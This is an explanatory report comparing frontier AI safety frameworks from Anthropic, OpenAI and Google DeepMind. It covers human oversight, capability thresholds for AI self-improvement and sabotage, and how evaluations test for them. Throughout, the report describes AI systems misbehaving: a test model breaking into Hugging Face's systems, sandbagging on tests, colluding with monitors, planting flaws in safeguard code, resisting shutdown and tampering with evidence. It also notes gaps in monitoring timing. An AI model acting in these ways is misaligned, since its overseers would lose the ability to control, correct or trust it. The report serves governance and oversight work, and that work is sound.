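# Human oversight in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

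## What these frameworks are and what they mean by human oversight

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models states which model abilities would be dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do when it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The frameworks cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developers' control. The companies mostly leave lesser concerns to other policies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework.

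Human oversight is people's ability to see what a model does, correct it and stop it. Many of the companies' promises about oversight depend on which dangerous abilities they have listed, because finding one of those abilities in a model requires them to strengthen their safeguards.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks use rules of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place." X is a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability. For example, X might be the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and Y might be filters that block such requests, together with protection against theft of the model. The company commits to the safeguard before it knows when, or whether, a model will reach X. This commitment requires little of the company while models are weak, and it is easier to agree on a safeguard before a finished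 product is waiting for it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and defined a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for each, the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow that path. Because a model could cross a CCL between two rounds of tests, the company planned "early warning evaluations" with a safety buffer, so that they would raise an alarm before the model reached the CCL. It aimed to repeat the tests after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) had grown sixfold. An alarm would lead to a response plan. If the safeguards were not ready, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols",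 such as more precise tests, which left the company considerable discretion.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels. A model that reaches the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have such safeguards during development, so the requirement covers OpenAI's training runs, even for a model it never intends to sell.

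What the rule requires (Y) has changed more than what triggers it (X). Anthropic's early policies attached a list of specific controls to each "AI Safety Level". Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It recommends instead that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, though Anthropic does not promise to follow all its recommendations on its own. An argument can take account of facts that nobody foresaw when drawing up a list. But it is harder for an outsider to check than a list of controls because it needs a competent judge, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what good risk assessment is. When reading or drafting a framework, it is therefore useful to check whether each Y names a control, an outcome (as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" does) or only an argument still to be made.

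### From one policy to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. Under it, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI (2025) later summarized the rule as allowing only models that scored "high" or below to stay in development.

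Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework on May 17, 2024, describing it as exploratory and hoping to have it working by early 2025. That version listed autonomy and machine-learning research among the dangerous capabilities, but treated both as risks of misuse by people. It left protection against AI that acts against humans of its own accord to future work. By version 3.0, in September 2025, the company had added critical capability levels (CCLs) for misalignment, which concern keeping control over the model itself.

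Also in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this type. Four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. None of them is Chinese. Not all twelve policies follow the if-then rule, since METR found no capability thresholds in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

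Legislators have since taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define tiers of risk. In May 2026 OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under the California law and its public summary for the European code. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it handles the most serious risks. Anthropic also meets its legal duties in separate documents and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company may be legally bound by one document but free to rewrite another, so it helps to check which one contains a promise.

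### The current versions

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Fifth version of 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Latest on the company's own list in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | April 15, 2025 | In use; OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026 |

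OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. Most of its text is older than the document's date and goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two events prompted OpenAI to rewrite it. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the old document no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

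Version 2 still applies for now, as OpenAI had published no successor by early December. OpenAI used it on September 1, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Some of OpenAI's most important oversight rules are therefore in posts on its website, and someone who reads only the Preparedness Framework will miss them.

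Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of the revisions changed the definition of a threshold. A quotation from the policy is therefore of little use without a version number. Each version ends with a changelog, which makes the differences easy to find.

### What can go wrong, and where

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses the model, such as a criminal who has it write malicious software. Misalignment means that the model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. It need not involve malice. A model that gets around a network restriction to finish a task is misaligned in this sense, even if the task was harmless. A company guards against misuse by watching its customers and partly by having the model refuse bad requests. Human oversight mainly addresses misalignment, which requires the company to watch the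 model itself. The same ability can create both dangers. For example, skill at finding security flaws is as useful to a model trying to get out of its test environment as it is to an attacker.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, while an alignment evaluation measures what it tends to do, such as whether it respects a restriction when breaking it would be convenient. The companies base their thresholds mainly on capability. Tendencies are harder to measure because they vary with circumstances and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect testing and manipulate it. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which the auditors try to bring out bad behavior (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

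Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage by AI systems illustrate how the two kinds of evidence fit together. At first, a developer may be able to argue that its model is not capable of serious sabotage. Once that becomes hard to maintain, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on restrictions and monitoring inside the company and on evidence that the model has no propensity to deceive. Human oversight is a useful extra precaution while the model is incapable of serious sabotage, but afterwards a large part of the argument for safety depends on it.

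The last distinction is between internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behavior closely. After release, it must guard against misuse and misalignment at a much larger scale. A model can pose risks even before release, when outsiders can't reach it, because staff may use tools with fewer restrictions than the public product and the model may have access to the code and data used to build its successor.

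Public documents cover internal deployment unevenly. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. Anthropic assesses the dangers its models pose in a Risk Report, published every three to six months. The report includes an unreleased model if the company has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company also promises an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model goes significantly beyond the risks it has already analyzed in public. Because the 30 days start with that finding, a model can be in use for some time before the public learns of it.

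### Overseeing models and reviewing decisions

Writers on these frameworks use "oversight" for both checking on the company and checking on the model. METR lists "oversight by third parties or boards" under accountability, where people check on the company. OpenAI means people checking on the model when it describes alignment as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". The Frontier Governance Framework nearly defines this kind of oversight by its opposite, loss of control, which it describes as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Strictly, only checking on the model is human oversight, and checking on the company is better called review of decisions.

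Different people do the monitoring and make the decisions. Engineers and security staff read alerts, investigate them and pause a training run if necessary. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of outside reviewers. Neither job can replace the other, because a conscientious board could approve a model that nobody can monitor, and a company could monitor a model well and still release it against the advice of every reviewer.

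Overseeing models is becoming harder, partly because models now act for longer. A person can read a chatbot's answer and judge it. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, may work for hours, and steps that look harmless individually can add up to data theft. OpenAI therefore uses automated investigators to examine the full sequence of a model's activity as well as single actions.

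Models also work faster than the people who watch them. OpenAI runs detectors on every token (the word fragments that make up a model's text) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system finding something worrying. For the gravest alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take their full time, the model can carry on for an hour, which is quick for a human inquiry but long enough for a capable agent to do a lot.

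Models are taking over AI companies' research, including research into the models' own safety, and this is the most awkward change for human oversight. Anthropic points out that AI systems used heavily within these companies could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to respond by using more AI. Anthropic wants to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems caused by humans or models, while OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, "including defending against other models". It is hard to see what else could keep up, but people who rely on one model to learn about another have to trust the model they rely on, and testing whether that trust is justified also requires oversight.

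Review of decisions has the same problem, because reviewers know the model mostly through what its overseers report. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that a model had crossed the company's threshold for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, Anthropic recommends examining thoroughly whether they have tampered with the key evidence.

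## Setting the capability thresholds that call for stronger oversight

A developer has to decide which abilities matter, and how much of each is too much, before it can test a model or strengthen a safeguard. Two abilities matter most for human oversight. One is evading the people and software that monitor the model. The other is doing AI research, which could produce better models faster than anyone can work out how to monitor them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI research, but they differ more on evasion, for which OpenAI has no threshold.

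### Models that could evade or undermine oversight

Anthropic calls its threshold "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own. Anthropic considers the threshold reached once such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that would permanently make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The definition includes systems that someone has directed toward sabotage, deliberately or by accident. Because the sabotage only has to be plausible, a company can't show that it is below the threshold just by arguing that sabotage is unlikely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later perhaps in government.

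Google DeepMind started with two levels of instrumental reasoning (a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal), which it described as illustrative. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google placed a model at Level 1 if it had enough situational awareness (the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". A model reached Level 2 if Google still could not rule this out when monitors read the model's output, including its working notes. Google suggested automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning for Level 1. It had no remedy yet for Level 2 and listed the problem as future work.

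Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) merged misalignment with machine-learning research and development (ML R&D) into one risk domain. The company had already connected the two in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) pointed out that developers would probably use models with strong research abilities to build further AI, and that such models might also act without direction. Version 3.1 drops Level 2 and keeps the old Level 1 definition almost word for word as the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A TCL is a threshold for significant but not severe harm, one tier below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

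The merger attached some practical requirements to the first level. Once a model reaches the TCL, Google will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from "high-risk internal deployments" such as using the model to automate ML research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards. Version 3.0 had no such requirements for misalignment. But version 3.1 has no replacement for Level 2, which was the only threshold at any of the three companies for when reading a model's output no longer works as a safeguard.

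The surviving definition is also loose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the new tier but calls this definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had met it. The commentary also describes this TCL as arguably the most important one to get right. But the phrase "cannot rule out" rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, since a company without a good test can't rule anything out.

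OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for its Tracked Categories. To qualify, an ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Abilities that don't meet all five criteria but still worry the company go on a second list, the Research Categories. Four of the five abilities on that list concern control of the model, and the other concerns nuclear and radiological weapons.

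| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety or capability tests than in real conditions | Use test methods that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper bound on ability |
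| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Turn this into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive, collude with the models that oversee it, or plant flaws in safeguard code | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |

None of the four abilities has its own High or Critical level. Two of the responses apply only if the model has already crossed a threshold for another ability. Astra meets this condition because OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity. But a model that was very good at undermining safeguards and unremarkable at biology, hacking and AI research would trigger neither response. OpenAI explains that its accounts of how autonomy would lead to harm are not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category. That is candid, but it means the abilities most relevant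 to human oversight have the weakest rules because they are the hardest to measure.

### Models that speed up AI research

The companies have written more precise thresholds for automated AI R&D. OpenAI's reason for having them is that a great acceleration in AI research could produce new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, so quickly that "our current oversight practices are insufficient" to catch them.

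A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers, compared with what they had in 2024, as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for this level is a set of security controls. OpenAI describes the level as a milestone by which it must have made real progress on the safety work it will need later.

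A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it is capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". When either appears, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

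Google has two CCLs for ML R&D. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends security level 3 for the first and level 4 for the second, on the research organization RAND's scale for protecting models against theft.

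Anthropic's threshold is the broadest in principle. It covers systems that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D. It considers this field easier to assess and closer to AI systems' current strengths, and acceleration there could quickly lead to all the other dangers.

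A model can cross Anthropic's threshold in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
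- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its capability threshold for AI R&D. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in March 2025 into the ability to automate entry-level research and the ability to accelerate progress dramatically, and redefined it in April and July 2026. Under the July definition, steady or slowing AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools, because whatever is holding it back might continue to do so. Anthropic wants to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

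### What doubling and a fivefold speed-up amount to

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. A threshold of 18, reached by simply doubling the 9, would be far too low.

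If effective scale grows by a factor of *g* in a baseline year, it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *k* × *t* over *t* years at *k* times the baseline rate. In Anthropic's case, the factor is 9 to the power 2, or 81.

Doubling researchers' productivity is a smaller change than doubling the rate of progress, as Anthropic points out. Extending its example, suppose AI tools make algorithms improve at twice the usual pace while computing power still grows threefold. The total gain for the year is 3 × 9 = 27, which is one and a half times the baseline rate of progress. To reach 81 without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their usual pace. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace of algorithmic improvement, since experiments also need computing time. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had made its researchers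 twice as productive and still be well below the threshold.

OpenAI's lagging indicator is met once progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for "several months." If that means seven months, by then the company will have made as much progress as it would have in 35 months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a sped-up generation, so seven months would be enough for about seven generations of models. Each further month spent waiting for confirmation would add another five months of progress at the 2024 pace.

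The difference between double and five times the rate is larger than it looks because the gains compound. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9, a year at double the rate gives 9 squared, or 81, while a year at five times the rate gives 9 to the power 5, or 59,049. The companies use different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's lagging indicator clearly describes a much more extreme situation.

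### Biological, chemical and cyber thresholds

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks mainly concern misuse, and most of them specify who would gain what from the model.

| Developer | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Non-novel weapons:* significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. *Novel weapons:* lets a well-resourced team do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
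| OpenAI | *High:* helps novices create known threats. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. | *High:* automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. |
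| Google DeepMind | *TCL:* helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. *CCL:* the same, with additional expected harm at severe scale. Both also cover radiological and nuclear threats. | *CCL:* helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

Google also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings.

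The cyber thresholds have a second role in human oversight. OpenAI warns that a model with both High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the sandboxes and monitoring around it, which could compromise the company's ability to deal with "all other risks". It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High level for cybersecurity. The framework lists no such requirement at the High level for self-improvement, even though a model at that level would be working alongside every researcher in the company, but a one-line revision could add it.

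### Ability, use or effect

Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold". Usage matters because a moderately capable model with access to a company's training code may be more dangerous than a highly capable one with no access to any systems. Anthropic's misalignment threshold therefore includes reliance and access as well as ability. This gives developers a useful incentive to restrict a model's access, since doing so can keep them below the threshold.

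A threshold that depends on how a company uses a model is hard to apply because use grows gradually, and the start of heavy reliance isn't announced the way a release is. Outsiders can test a public model's abilities, but only the company can tell them about internal use. Such a threshold therefore works only if someone is responsible for recording the model's permissions and the company's reliance on it, and for comparing that record with the threshold.

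Some of the R&D thresholds are defined by an effect, the pace of progress, rather than by a model's ability or use. Google defines its acceleration level this way because it expects acceleration to come from models integrated into workflows "rather than the model alone", which a test of a single model would miss. But an effect can be observed only after it has begun. It can also have other causes, so Anthropic had to add a condition about attribution.

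### Early or late

A company may be late to notice that its own research is accelerating, even if it is watching for this. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred. The disclosure was in an amended prospectus filed in early November 2026, before the company's planned stock market listing. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its R&D threshold.

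About a week later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a second amendment, of November 10, in which the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Anthropic could make the determination without waiting for a model that fit the description because its definition includes the words "observe or expect", which have no equivalent in OpenAI's lagging indicator.

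Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to get early warning. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an alert threshold signals that a model is nearing a CCL, while a TCL marks a lesser harm that already needs attention. Google may move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges the risk acceptable and the CCL still distant. That is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but it means outsiders can't treat it as a fixed commitment.

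Setting a threshold too early also has drawbacks. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. A year later, Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had described did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it reduced the threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. The R&D threshold may have the same problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as an early warning threshold and finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed it. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. If models keep crossing a threshold without posing much danger, the people who enforce it will be tempted to move it.

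Several thresholds with increasingly strict consequences would reduce that temptation. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it has not yet added any for AI R&D. Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current on December 2, three weeks after declaring the existing threshold met.

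### A number or a judgment

Anthropic's factor of two looks like the most exact threshold of all, and its first serious test came in the second half of 2026. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said it might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

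METR then did its own study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from this that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

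An estimate of 1.3 to 3 can't settle whether a company has passed a threshold of 2. More data might narrow the range, but the evidence is also hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence the evaluators saw had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check how the estimate relates to the threshold.

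Anthropic's latest redefinition took effect on July 8, one week before the date when METR thinks a model could plausibly cross the threshold. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the change, and nothing indicates that it changed the wording to avoid a crossing. But a company that edits a threshold when its models are close to it will find it hard to convince outsiders that this wasn't the motive. Publishing the assessment under both the old and the new wording would help.

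Thresholds can also use descriptive terms instead of numbers. Google's acceleration level depends on progress "substantially accelerating", and its TCL and CCL for biological and similar weapons differ in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for not explaining how these terms differ in practice. Such wording can cover evidence that nobody anticipated and avoids disputes over results close to a numerical cutoff, but nobody outside the company can show that it has been applied wrongly.

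On balance, Anthropic's factor of two is a better threshold than "substantially", despite the trouble it caused. METR and Cotra could dispute Anthropic's position because it had committed itself to a number, and "substantially" is too vague to dispute in the same way. But Anthropic's definition lacks a rule for uncertainty. A drafter who chooses a number should also specify the measure, the baseline period and what happens when the estimated range spans the threshold. The cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed unless the company can show that it hasn't been.

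### The objection to OpenAI's line

The May 2026 essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes too late, can't be measured and leaves OpenAI to certify itself.

The argument that the indicators come too late is strong. The leading indicator requires an agent that is already better at research than the best humans, and by then there is little left to warn about. For the lagging indicator, the essay takes "several months" as six and estimates roughly three years of progress. That is slightly high, because six months at five times the normal pace gives 30 months of progress, and seven gives 35. However, the essay assumes that research jumps straight from normal speed to five times normal. A gradual rise would add the progress made at two, three and four times the pace, so the true total would probably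 be larger.

OpenAI partly answers this in a passage the essay does not discuss. The company also requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and it promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. If OpenAI forecasts well, it will act before either indicator appears. But OpenAI doesn't say how it makes these forecasts, and its record is poor. It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level in cybersecurity before the update.

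The essay points out that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement", explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent, or say how long "several months" is. Progress is also hard to measure. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how fast the algorithms used in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) become more efficient, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a threefold range for what the essay calls the best-measured trend. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, where measurement is even worse. OpenAI's own criteria require a Tracked Category to be measurable, so the company should accept this objection.

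However, lowering OpenAI's threshold to address the complaint about lateness would make it more useful as a warning but harder to apply, because of the measurement problem. The essay compares OpenAI's factor of five unfavorably with Anthropic's factor of two, but a smaller acceleration is harder to distinguish from noise. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, includes two, so it can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. The same range is well below five, so it would be enough to show that Anthropic had not reached a fivefold speed-up.

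The essay's discussion of self-certification cites OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.5. Outside organizations, including the US and British government institutes for AI testing, evaluated the model's biological or cyber abilities, and the firm Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging. No outside organization evaluated it for self-improvement. OpenAI could have that evaluated externally without changing the threshold.

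The essay proposes replacing the indicators with a limit based on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI would have to halt when an independent body found a horizon of two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper without AI for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The essay assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, which left about two years to prepare.

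This limit is attractive because everyone could predict when it would be reached. A company could plan its safeguards around that date and could not easily dispute the limit's meaning afterwards. The essay acknowledges that two months is "somewhat arbitrary", but this is a minor fault, since speed limits are also arbitrary. The limit would still need to define a month, because two months of working time is about 330 hours, while two calendar months are about 1,460. The difference is a little over two doublings, or more than seven months at the assumed rate.

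A more serious problem is that capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", to quote the full title of a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. To establish a two-month horizon, testers need tasks that take skilled people about that long, and they need to know how long people actually take. Such tasks are slow and expensive to produce. The METR post also covers public models, while the danger from self-improvement begins with models that only their developer can use. And a model that sandbags would appear to have a shorter horizon than it does.

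A time horizon also describes only which well-defined tasks one model can complete half the time. It doesn't show how much a company's research has sped up, which depends on computing power, how staff use the model and how many copies they run. Research could reach a dangerous pace while the model's horizon is still under two months, or the horizon could pass two months while something else holds the research back.

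The proposal would therefore work better as an earlier threshold than as a replacement for OpenAI's. If outsiders with access to internal models found that one had crossed a published time horizon, OpenAI could be required to specify its Critical safeguards and have its research pace independently assessed. The order to halt could then depend on that assessment, with a stated number of months instead of "several".

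## Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

A company can't directly test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the test would require someone to make one. It has to test something safer and infer the danger from the result, and each step of that inference can go wrong in a different way.

### The procedure, with biology as the example

Testers begin with a threat model, which sets out who might do the harm, what they would have to accomplish, and where they would fail without the model's help. Anthropic has one for each of its biological and chemical thresholds. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns novices and known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons and teams that lack a world-leading specialist. The two thresholds need different tests because clear instructions might be all a novice needs but would help such a team very little.

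The testers then choose proxy tasks, which require similar abilities but are safe to do. Anthropic described its choices in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026. For the lower threshold, the model had to plan, from start to finish, how to obtain a pathogen and answer virology questions that included images. For the higher threshold, it had to design RNA sequences in a challenge that 57 skilled people had also attempted.

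Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance, because a weaker one would make it look safer than it is. They call this elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a weapons test however much it knows, so Anthropic runs many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version without that training. Even this version has occasionally refused. Testers also have to give the model the tools and repeated attempts that a determined user would. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

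A score means little until the testers compare it with what people can do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used these comparisons, among others:

| Test | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80, which Anthropic considers notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All five met for 1 pathogen |
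| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | 4, comparable to a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |

The DNA test shows how a proxy can fail. Anthropic found that the test's automatic scoring could reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

The testers should also add a safety margin. A result applies to one version of the model and to the techniques known at the time, but the company will keep training the model and users will find better ways of using it. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, that margin lasts almost ten months. If progress is twice as fast, it lasts less than five. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain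 to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict margins with confidence. It relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

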